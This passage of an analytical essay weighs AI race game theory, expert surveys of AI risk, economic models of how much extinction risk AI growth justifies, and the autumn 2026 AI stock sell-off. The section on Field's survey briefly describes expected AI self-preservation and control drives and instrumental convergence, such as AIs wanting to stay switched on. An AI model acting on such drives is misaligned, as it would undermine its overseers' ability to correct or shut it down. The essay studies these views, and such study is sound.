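Rivals might also prevent each other from winning. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance. If the threat worked, no state could achieve that dominance, and racing unilaterally would lose most of its value. But *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat isn't credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. If so, the plan gives no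 security against a secret project, though fear of sabotage could still provoke a war.

The country that comes second may still gain something. Abraham and colleagues give it a positive payoff because it can adopt AGI that someone else developed, and they acknowledge that learning from a leader's mistakes might sometimes be better than leading. A losing country that shares many of the winner's values may also get much of what it wanted.

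Governments can try to make losing the race less harmful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should make its AI ecosystem more resilient and learn to counter its adversaries' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. In the invented race, this could raise the loser's payoff from 0 to 4. With *p* at 5% and *q* at 20%, a state whose rival was racing would then get 2.8 by holding back and 1.6 by racing, so it would hold back, whereas before the change it would have raced.

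That would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken, which is only a modest improvement. A state would no longer race out of fear, but it would still race if it expected its rival to give way, since a lone racer would get a payoff of 8.5.

Most of these models assume that speed adds danger. In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues instead that faster development could make relations between states more stable. Abraham and colleagues accept that their results may change if speed and risk are unrelated. But anyone defending racing on these grounds has to show that speed does not make the AI itself more dangerous, because a clearer balance of power would not help if both sides lost control.

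The race isn't zero-sum even if the winner takes everything. In the invented race, the winner gets 10 and the loser nothing, but both lose 20 in a catastrophe, so both would be better off if it were prevented.

### When there is much more to share

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in a 2018 talk, and again in his 2024 essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, that AI could make sharing more attractive than fighting. "Paretotopian" combines "utopia" with the name of the economist Vilfredo Pareto, and describes futures in which nearly everyone is better off and almost nobody is worse off. Dividing a fixed amount of resources between two rivals is zero-sum, but if AI multiplied the total by 1,000, both could become enormously richer, and taking most of it would bring either one little extra benefit.

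Suppose two states each own half of all wealth and value every doubling of their own wealth equally. If total wealth grows a thousandfold and they split it evenly, each gets about 10 doublings. A state that seizes 90% gets about 10.8. If a failed attempt would leave it no richer than before, it should try only if its chance of success is at least 92%. If total wealth grew by only 50%, an even split would give each state 0.58 doublings and a successful seizure 1.43, so a state should try whenever its chance of success was above 41%.

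The greedy state gains the same extra 0.85 of a doubling in both cases, but with growth it has much more to lose. The argument is stronger if a war would also destroy what the states already had. Drexler also thinks most people care less about the last doubling than about the first. Someone with $100,000 a year would care much more about reaching $200,000 than about receiving $200 million instead of $100 million.

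A larger shared prize would also change the game. If restraint in the invented race led to joint development worth 9 to each state instead of 6, racing alone at a 5% risk would no longer be tempting, because it is worth only 8.5. The prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt. This only works if restraint means building AI together more slowly, because two states that gave it up altogether would have no thousandfold gain to divide.

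Drexler admits that no amount of growth can satisfy everyone if people want higher status or more power than their neighbours. He thinks technology could keep states secure even when one owns much more than another, but says the question needs more work. The argument also applies only to people who foresee the expansion and treat it as a single decision. If AI brings growth of 50% at a time, as a gradualist might expect, states will face the 41% temptation repeatedly and may never face the 92% one.

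Promises to share are also hard to enforce. Tan calculates how much of the prize the loser would need to receive for competitors to make the same choice as a planner who counts both sides' losses. In the example with an 80% chance of safety and a loss of 20 from catastrophe, the loser would need about 44%, and an even split would remove any incentive to go first. He suggests a "windfall clause", an agreement to redistribute the profits from AGI.

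His other remedy is to make developers hand over a large deposit that they lose if they deploy AGI without an independent safety certificate. To remove the suicide region completely, the deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from the catastrophe. Tan concedes that nobody could pay that much if the catastrophe were the end of the world, but thinks a smaller deposit could still discourage some unsafe deployments, especially those that risk a survivable disaster.

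The windfall clause has the opposite problem, because it is easy to sign but the winner may be able to ignore it. If superintelligence gives its owner complete dominance, no court or foreign army could make that owner hand over a 44% share. The promise to share is therefore least credible in the winner-takes-all world where Tan needs it most. Sharing would be more believable if both states held part of the system from the start, for example by running a joint project that neither could operate alone.

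## Expert surveys and growth models: whether good and bad outcomes average out

The risks and payoffs in the race models are assumptions. To get better numbers, researchers have asked AI experts how likely good and bad outcomes are, and economists have calculated how large a risk a given gain would justify. Both approaches rely on averages, and the average of a wonderful future and a terrible one can look neutral.

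### Five outcomes

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covers 2,778 researchers, who answered nearly the same questions as before in October 2023. AI Impacts asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. The survey gives results for the 2,704 who answered this question.

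| Long-run impact | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as people flourishing far more than now | 23% | 10% |
| Good on balance | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Bad on balance | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 9% | 5% |

The 21% for a neutral outcome is an average probability, so it doesn't mean that 21% of researchers expect AI to make little difference. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, more than half gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

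An impact could be neutral because AI changes little, or because large gains and losses cancel out. The question is about humanity as a whole, so a future in which A gains 5 and B loses 5 might count as neutral, even though it isn't neutral for either of them. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks wide uncertainty is wise but expecting a neutral outcome makes little sense. He is probably right if neutral means that little changes, since machines that do every job better and more cheaply would hardly leave life as it was, but it is easier to imagine gains and losses cancelling out.

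We can also turn the answers into a single score. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which covers a 2019 survey with the same question, lists the five outcomes with values from 2 (extremely good) to −2 (extremely bad). With these values, the mean probabilities from 2023 give an average score of 0.39, a little better than neutral. But on this scale, extinction is only twice as bad as an outcome that is bad on balance. If extinction counts as −10, the average is −0.33. The average is negative whenever extinction is valued below about −6.3, so the same probabilities can support an optimistic or a pessimistic conclusion.

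AI Impacts has since published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which reports the results of a 2024 survey. The paper's subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". These researchers also answered before the break-ins of summer 2026.

In October 2026 the online publication Cybernews ran a much smaller survey of 103 AI researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly half (48.5%) expected a very or fairly good long-term effect on humanity, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. Unlike the 9% from 2023, which is an average probability, the 9.7% is a share of respondents. If every researcher gave extinction a 9% chance, none would name it as the outcome they expect.

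### Who answers, and what they are asked

Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. AI Impacts found that most of the groups it compared responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody can compare the opinions of people who answered with those of people who didn't.

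Counting the researchers who didn't answer could change the result a lot. Of those who answered, 38% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. The share among all the researchers contacted would be about 6% if none of the others agreed, and about 91% if they all did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone can't rule them out.

Bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. Someone who expects AI to be very powerful soon might be unusually hopeful, unusually frightened, or both.

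Estimates of AI risk can depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard on AI and extinction, the organisers asked the audience how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. AI Impacts had asked researchers almost the same question two years earlier. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the researchers' median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, while the audience's median was between 40% and 60% and its mean 50.5%. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most, though AI had also advanced a good deal between the surveys.

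Wording seems to matter less for extinction than for dates. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two of four versions of a question about outcomes like extinction. Three versions had a median of 5% and the other had 10%. But the researchers surveyed gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better than people by 2047, and an even chance that machines could fully automate every *occupation* only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a gap of 69 years is hard to defend. Mowshowitz suggests using the earlier date and mostly ignoring the later one. He may be right, but choosing the more sensible answer relies on one's own judgement as much as on the experts'.

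The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, asked its panel of AI experts what share of the panel would, in 2030, describe AI progress as matching a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which FRI's report mistakenly presented as the probability of rapid progress. The two quantities can be very different. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would have answered 23%. *Introducing LEAP* records that FRI corrected the report after criticism.

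The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to experts, to superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of prediction, and to the public. In spring 2026 it asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median expert gave an even chance by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. We can't infer from these dates whether the forecasters expect AI to be dangerous.

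"Catastrophe" also covers very different events. That spring, FRI asked about a disaster caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people, according to insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. In a late 2025 Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered in several rounds, a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. If the world carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of doing that much harm by 2030, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Because $100 billion is only about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, those higher percentages are not necessarily more alarming than a 5% chance of extinction.

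### Why experts disagree

These surveys collect probabilities but not the reasons for them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, instead asked 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students how far they agreed with nine statements. Their answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

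The two clusters' views overlap. Of the participants, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20% must therefore have agreed with both, assuming that everyone rated both statements. The two views are compatible, just as someone can think that passengers exaggerate the danger of flying and still want engineers to worry about crashes.

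Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety. He asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, and only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of it.) He also asked about "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with that term, 15% thought we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

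Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. People who worry about AI also have more reason to read about its dangers, so the worry may come first. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had been through the same Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey.

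Field also tested whether reading could change participants' minds. Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts were a warning about AI's goals by the computer scientist Stuart Russell; Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about other technologies; and a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article on blocking malicious use of AI, which does not discuss extinction and served as the comparison. Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They found Russell's text the most convincing.

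Field concludes that the two worldviews are robust. But only 87 people reached the ratings after the reading, about 22 for each text, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. If sceptics merely lacked information, we might expect a good text to change their views at least a little, though they read for only five minutes. Some participants also had specific objections. One compared extending a trend in AI progress to predicting the stock market. Another thought the biggest misconception was that catastrophe would come from rogue AI, when it might instead build up from slow harms to society.

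Field emailed 1,090 people, and roughly 10% replied. Those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, so the share of the whole profession that wants researchers to be concerned could be lower than the survey's 77%.

### An average is not an outcome

Suppose AI has a 90% chance of making everyone 10 units better off and a 10% chance of making everyone 90 units worse off. The average change is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. Neither outcome leaves people about as well off as before, so the average alone could mislead someone into expecting little change. If the loss were 180 units instead of 90, the average would be −9, even though AI would still have a 90% chance of making everyone better off.

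Averages across people can mislead in the same way. If half of experts put the chance of extinction at zero and the other half put it at 18%, the mean would be 9%, an estimate none of them held. When AI Impacts asked researchers about extremely bad outcomes, the mean was 9% and the median 5%, because a minority gave much higher figures than the rest.

Averages can still help with decisions. An insurer that took 10,000 separate gambles like the one above would end up near zero, because its many small gains would cover its few large losses. Humanity can take the gamble only once, and extinction would leave nobody to benefit from later gains. Economists still average over such gambles, but they use utility, a measure of how good each outcome is for people, instead of money. Whether the gamble seems worth taking then depends on how much utility people gain from becoming richer and how much they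 lose by dying.

### How much risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this method to extinction. He starts from the value that economists usually place on an American life, around $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 for each remaining year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

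A one-period version of the problem is easy to work through. Set consumption today at 1, the utility of being dead at 0 and the utility of life today at 6, to match Jones's figure. AI either multiplies everyone's consumption by 10 or, with probability *p*, kills everyone. If *u*(10) is the utility of being ten times richer, the gamble is worth taking when

(1 − *p*) × *u*(10) > 6.

With logarithmic utility, *u*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c*, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Being ten times richer raises utility from 6 to 8.30, so people should accept a risk of up to 1 − 6/8.30, or about 28%. Economists also often assume a risk aversion of 2, which here means *u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*. Each doubling then adds half as much utility as the one before, and utility stays below 7 however rich people get. Being ten times richer raises utility from 6 to 6.9, so the highest acceptable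 risk is about 13%.

| AI multiplies consumption by | Highest acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Highest acceptable risk, risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 28% | 13% |
| 100 | 43% | 14% |
| Infinity | 100% | 14% |

With logarithmic utility, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction, an implication Jones finds unappealing. With a risk aversion of 2, no amount of wealth can justify a risk above one in seven. Both formulas use the same value of life today and differ only in how quickly the benefit of extra money declines.

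In Jones's first model, society can stop using AI whenever it likes. Each year of AI adds 10% to consumption and carries a 1% risk of extinction, a figure he admits he made up. Since a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. As people get richer, however, they value their lives more highly compared with consumption. They should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

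With logarithmic utility, people should stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have run a 33% risk of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the risk were 2% a year, the first year's risk would be as bad as losing 12% of consumption, while the gain would be only 10%, so they should never start under either assumption about utility.

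The 4% is much lower than the 13% in the one-period version because a society that can stop at any point will do so while the gamble still leaves it better off on average. At 13%, people are no better off on average for taking the gamble.

Jones's second model is closer to the one-period version. Extinction comes immediately or not at all, and survivors enjoy growth of 10% a year instead of 2%. With a risk aversion of 2, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. Even instant infinite consumption raises it only to 7.1%, half the one-in-seven limit in the table. Jones's limit is lower because he compares AI with a future in which people would keep getting richer anyway, so AI has less to add than it does in the table, where the baseline is life today.

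Longer lives matter far more than wealth in this model, because people who are already rich gain little from more money but would still gain a lot from more years of life. If AI also halved the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29%.

Jones's model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. In August 2025, he announced that an error in his code had affected the results. With the corrected code, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

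### Surgery for everyone

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when a launch would be best for people already alive, and his argument centres on longer lives. These people have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately, rather than never, would therefore lengthen the average life if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *p* is the risk of extinction. This is true for any *p* below 97%.

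Bostrom prefers to compare building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, a comparison people sometimes make. The patient will die without the operation, whereas someone playing Russian roulette could put down the gun and go on living. Bostrom thinks we are all in the patient's position, since about 170,000 people die every day.

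The 97% depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. Bostrom also considers a discount rate of 3%, which makes each year worth 3% less than the one before. Applying that rate here lowers the highest acceptable risk to about 44%. If medicine added only 20 years rather than 1,360, the limit without discounting would be 33%, close to Jones's figure for a doubled lifespan.

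Bostrom also does not recommend launching a system that has a 97% chance of killing everyone, because waiting might make it safer. Suppose the risk today is 50%. Under his life-expectancy assumptions, people alive now should wait about nine years if safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, but only about four if it halves the risk each year. If it removes only a hundredth each year, they should launch at once, because they would lose more to ordinary deaths while waiting than they would gain from such slow progress.

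In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom favours developing AI quickly and then pausing briefly before full use. He warns that a badly organised pause could do more harm than good. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Future people and consent

A natural objection to such calculations is that they leave out future generations. Bostrom deliberately left them out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and in the preface to an online version he emphasises that the best timing, all things considered, also depends on factors he omitted.

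It is not true of Jones, who counts people not yet born but gives less weight to the distant future. As his model gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI only makes people richer, because extinction would destroy an almost endless future for a limited gain. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk in one example rises above 90%, because everyone in that future would live longer too.

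That result is very sensitive to small changes in the discount rate. Jones adjusts the rate for births and deaths, which leaves 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it. Total welfare is roughly proportional to one divided by this rate, so halving the death rate makes the future look 11 times as valuable. Jones also gives an example without any discounting, in which the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles their lifespans. The acceptable risk is then 50%, which is still very high, so concern for future people doesn't automatically favour caution.

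Consent is a problem for both models. Bostrom's heart patient can refuse the operation, but a superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk, including people who had said no. His calculation also gives the same result whether everyone shares a risk or some people are sacrificed for others. Few people would call it an improvement if someone killed 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, yet the average would rise from the 40 years each they have now to 42.

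Jones acknowledges a related difficulty. His planner treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, since each person has the same chance of dying either way, but many people think extinction is worse. In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader similarly noted that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another participant agreed, but replied that people may want their parents to have happy lives too, which is a reason to hurry.

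People who agree about the odds could still disagree about whether to take the gamble. Jones points out that poorer people have more to gain from extra consumption and should accept more risk to get it. In the one-period version with a risk aversion of 2, someone with half the average consumption should accept a risk of up to 26% to become ten times richer, but someone with twice the average should accept only about 6%. Any single limit on risk would be too high for some people and too low for others.

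### Who receives the gains

The poorer person's 26% is based on the assumption that AI makes the poor ten times richer along with everyone else. But AI could move income from people who work to people who own capital, such as data centres and shares in AI companies. In the slides for a talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) lists the division of national income between labour and capital among AI's main implications.

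Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. AI doubles output to 200, but the workers' share falls from 60% to 25%, so they now receive 50 and the owners 150. The outcome is positive-sum because the economy has gained 100, but the workers have lost 10.

Faster growth makes this kind of loss less likely. If output grows by half, workers come out ahead as long as they receive more than 40% of it. If it doubles, they need more than 30%, and if it grows tenfold, more than 6%. A much smaller shift of income towards capital could therefore leave workers worse off under the modest growth that gradualists expect than under the explosive growth that optimists hope for.

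The split also affects how much extinction risk each group should accept. With a risk aversion of 2, the formula gives a worker and an owner who both start with average consumption a utility of 6. If AI cuts the worker's consumption by a sixth, the worker's utility falls to 5.8, so the worker should reject AI even if it is perfectly safe. The owner's consumption rises to 3.75 times its starting level and utility reaches 6.73, so the owner should accept up to an 11% chance of extinction. If the owners decide, the workers face the same risk of extinction and also lose consumption.

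The experts in the Delphi study gave "inequality and unemployment" more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risk. Only four other risks stayed above 10% in that scenario, including the centralisation of power.

In the invented economy, the owners could give 20 of their 150 to the workers, leaving the workers with 70 and the owners with 130, both more than they had before AI. Such a deal is always possible when total gains exceed total losses and income can move freely between the groups, and many workers already own some shares through their pensions. But somebody has to arrange the transfer, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that workers would have less power to demand it once the economy needed their labour less.

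## Market evidence: whether an AI crash leaves everyone worse off

Some critics of the AI boom argue that it will hurt people who never chose to bet on AI, whether or not the investment pays off. If AI never earns back what companies spend on it, they expect the boom to collapse into a recession. If it does, they expect the money to come from replacing workers.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (late 2025) comes closest to the first half of this argument. It warns that the AI bubble will hurt everyone, however it bursts. (In a bubble, investors pay far more for assets than those assets will ever earn.) CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) covers the second half, asking what would happen if the optimists were right about AI and this was bad for the economy.

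The combined argument is a dilemma, so it works only if one of its two cases must happen and both are bad for everyone.

### What the dilemma leaves out

AI may or may not pay off for the companies that build it, and either way it may or may not replace many workers, so there are four possible cases.

| | AI replaces many workers | AI mostly helps people work |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies earn enough to justify their spending | Profits and job losses | Profits and more productive workers |
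| AI companies don't earn enough | A market crash and job losses | A market crash, then useful tools |

The dilemma omits the top right case, in which AI companies prosper by making people better at their jobs. It also omits the bottom left case, in which investors and workers both lose, which is worse than either of the dilemma's two bad outcomes.

Moderate success would probably fall in the bottom right. The Bulletin cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain & Company that AI companies would need $2 trillion in annual revenue to pay for the data centres needed to meet demand, and that they will probably fall $800 billion short. They would still receive $1.2 trillion a year from customers who presumably think AI is worth the price, but investors who had counted on $2 trillion would lose money.

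The economist Daron Acemoglu has a much lower estimate. He expects AI to add between 1.1% and 1.6% to GDP, the value of everything an economy produces, over ten years. In an American economy of about $30 trillion, this comes to between $330 billion and $480 billion a year by the end of the decade. His estimate predates the coding agents of 2026 and may well be too low. But if it is right, AI could be useful and most people could keep their jobs while many investors lose their money. How bad this would be for everyone else depends on how far the investors' losses spread.

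### When AI succeeds and the economy doesn't

CitriniResearch, an investment research firm, published its essay in February 2026, written as a memo from June 2028. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, AI has exceeded everyone's expectations, but US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak.

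The trouble begins when coding agents make software so cheap to write that companies can demand large discounts from their software suppliers. The suppliers cut staff and spend part of the savings on AI, and companies in other industries do the same. Laid-off workers spend less or take worse jobs. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to $45,000 as an Uber driver. Businesses that sold to these workers lose revenue, so they cut costs by buying more AI.

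The memo's losses are concentrated among well-paid office workers, and the top 10% of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending. A 2% fall in white-collar employment therefore cuts spending on non-essentials by 3% to 4%. Investment funds have also lent heavily to software companies, partly with money from life insurance customers, and those loans start to default in 2027. By 2028 people are wondering whether borrowers with excellent credit records can still repay their mortgages.

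One of the memo's examples shows where the argument is weak. A company cuts its annual spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its workers lose $30 million. Its AI supplier gains $15 million, and the remaining $15 million goes to the company's owners as profit or to its customers as lower prices. So far this is a transfer, with gains equal to the losses.

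It becomes a net loss if the winners spend less of the money than the workers would have. Suppose the workers would have spent $27 million of it and the winners spend only $20 million. Other businesses then lose $7 million in sales and may lay off some of their own workers. It is plausible that the winners would spend less, because rich people tend to save more. But their savings can finance new investment, and central banks can encourage this by cutting interest rates. CitriniResearch doubts that rate cuts would help, and describes the cycle of layoffs and lower spending as having no natural brake. The claim that there is no brake goes too far, since falling prices and government payments to households would both slow the cycle.

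The memo also popularised the phrase "ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in national statistics but never circulates through the economy. But output can't grow for long without buyers, and every sale is income for someone. If workers aren't getting that income, owners, other companies or foreigners are. That may be grossly unfair, but it isn't lose-lose. Even in the memo, the owners of computing power become enormously rich, and Taiwan and South Korea do well by making the hardware.

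Some of the destruction the memo describes also benefits customers. In the memo, AI agents push the commission paid by home buyers from at least 2.5% to below 1%. On a $400,000 house, the buyer saves more than $6,000 and the estate agent loses the same amount.

The real economy has so far diverged from the memo's scenario. In the memo, the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds starts falling in late 2026, from 4.3% to 3.2% within four months, because investors expect people to spend less. The actual rate on 4 December was 5.02%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The memo also has AI companies thriving while the rest of the economy suffers, but on that day AI shares fell sharply while most shares outside technology held up better. It is too early to rule the scenario out, because the memo has the economy in recession by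 the second quarter of 2027, after two quarters of falling output.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

In the autumn, investors worried about the other half of the dilemma. The US Federal Reserve had raised interest rates in September for the first time in more than three years. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite reached a record on 6 October, and the selling began soon afterwards, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens but damage is limited by afternoon bounce*. A month later, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, reported that the S&P 500 had fallen 4.4% after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centres.

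In the worst week, which ended on 20 November, the Nasdaq fell 10%, its biggest weekly fall since March 2020, according to NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week*. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, puts the loss in the market value of Nasdaq companies at more than $4 trillion. Investors had hoped that Anthropic's stock market debut, the largest ever, would lift the market, but its shares gained 17% at first and then finished the week close to their starting price. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 23% despite having just reported that its quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year, to $115.8 billion.

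Prices then swung in both directions. On 23 November Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned less than two weeks earlier over a personal scandal. Nvidia's shares jumped 31% and the Nasdaq 6.5%, according to International Business Times' *Nasdaq Drops 1.8% as Nvidia Tumbles 5% and Chip Stocks Retreat*. Two days later the Nasdaq-100, which covers the exchange's biggest companies, briefly fell to 20% below its October record but recovered most of that day's losses by the close. An index of chipmakers was still down more than 43% from its June peak. Over all of November, the Nasdaq Composite lost only 3.8%, according to The Bull's *Nasdaq Composite Finds Some Relief Into December* (2026).

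The next shock came on 4 December, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had been stuck at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below the company's internal target. The Nasdaq fell 2.4% that day. It still rose over the week, as Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks* reports, and closed about 7% above its 20 November level.

The OpenAI figure is uncertain. In September Axios had put the company's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. OpenAI is privately held and publishes no accounts, so outsiders can't tell whether one report was wrong or the two reports measured different things.

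By early December there was no clear sign of a recession. The economy had grown at an annual rate of 3.4% in the latest quarter, helped by AI investment. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 85,000, but unemployment fell to 4%, partly because people left the workforce. A separate survey found that consumers' mood had improved, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries*. One month of weak hiring is limited evidence, and falling share prices usually take more than a few weeks to affect jobs.

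### Why prices fell, and who lost

Analysts disagree about the cause. In The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026), Derek Halpenny of the bank MUFG calls Huang's return a sideshow and blames higher interest rates, which make the AI expansion harder to finance. The technology analyst Dan Ives, whom Croucher quotes, sees a panic with several causes, including the elections, Nvidia's troubles and the Federal Reserve.

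Nvidia's 31% jump suggests that investors cared about Huang's absence, but the selling resumed the next day, so it can't have been their only worry. Interest rates don't explain every fall either. On 25 November the ten-year rate was dropping while AI shares plunged. Halpenny's explanation fits the whole autumn better than any one day, since companies that need to borrow for years are affected by the level of rates as well as by daily changes.

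The cause of a crash determines whether anyone gained what shareholders lost. Suppose a share will pay its owner 5 a year forever. If investors want a return of 5%, they will pay 100 for it. If interest rates rise and they want 6.25%, they will pay only 80. The company is doing as well as before, and anyone who buys the share now gets a higher return than someone who paid 100.

Now suppose rates stay the same but a cheaper rival forces the company to cut its prices, so the share pays only 2.5 a year and is worth 50. Shareholders have lost half their money, but customers save the other 2.5 every year. If the share instead pays less because AI turns out to be less useful than investors believed, no one gains the missing 2.5, though no one would ever have had it.

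The share price falls of 4 December look partly like money moving between rivals. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI, fell 12%. Oracle, which has a $300 billion data-centre contract with OpenAI, fell more than 9%. Anthropic's shares rose 4.1%, reaching a record high, according to the German investors' article *KI-Beben an der Wall Street* (2026). One analyst quoted by Kiplinger thinks demand for AI is shifting between companies and has not collapsed.

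### Transfers and real losses

If someone sells a share for 100 and it then falls to 40, the buyer loses 60 and the seller is 60 better off than if they had kept it. The crash moves wealth from the buyer to the seller without destroying physical goods such as food or housing.

An idle data centre is a real loss. If a company spends 100 on a building and chips that nobody wants to use, and sells them for 40, the missing 60 represents work and materials that could have made something else. The company wasted them when it built the data centre, and the crash only reveals the waste. A crash also causes a real loss if a bank that has lost money on AI refuses to lend 100 to a bakery that would have turned it into 120, because the extra 20 never exists. When a worker who would have produced $50,000 worth of goods in a year is unemployed for that year, unemployment benefits can spread the loss among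 taxpayers but can't replace the goods.

Estimates of what a crash would cost often confuse lost wealth with lost production. Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned that a crash on the scale of the one in 2000 could wipe out more than $20 trillion of American households' wealth and $15 trillion belonging to foreign investors. These are falls in the price of what people own, so they don't mean that $35 trillion of production would be lost. Production could still fall sharply, because people who feel poorer spend less. In a Gallup survey cited by the Bulletin, 62% of Americans said they owned shares.

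Power plants fall under both headings. The Bulletin reports that American utilities plan to invest $1.4 trillion in electricity infrastructure between 2025 and 2030, much of it for data centres. Suppose a new power plant costs 100 a year to pay off, with a data centre covering 80 and local households 20. If the data centre closes and the plant finds no other customers, the plant is wasted and the households may have to pay all 100. Some states are introducing exit fees for data centres that leave early, which can shift the cost from households to the company that wanted the plant, although the plant is still wasted.

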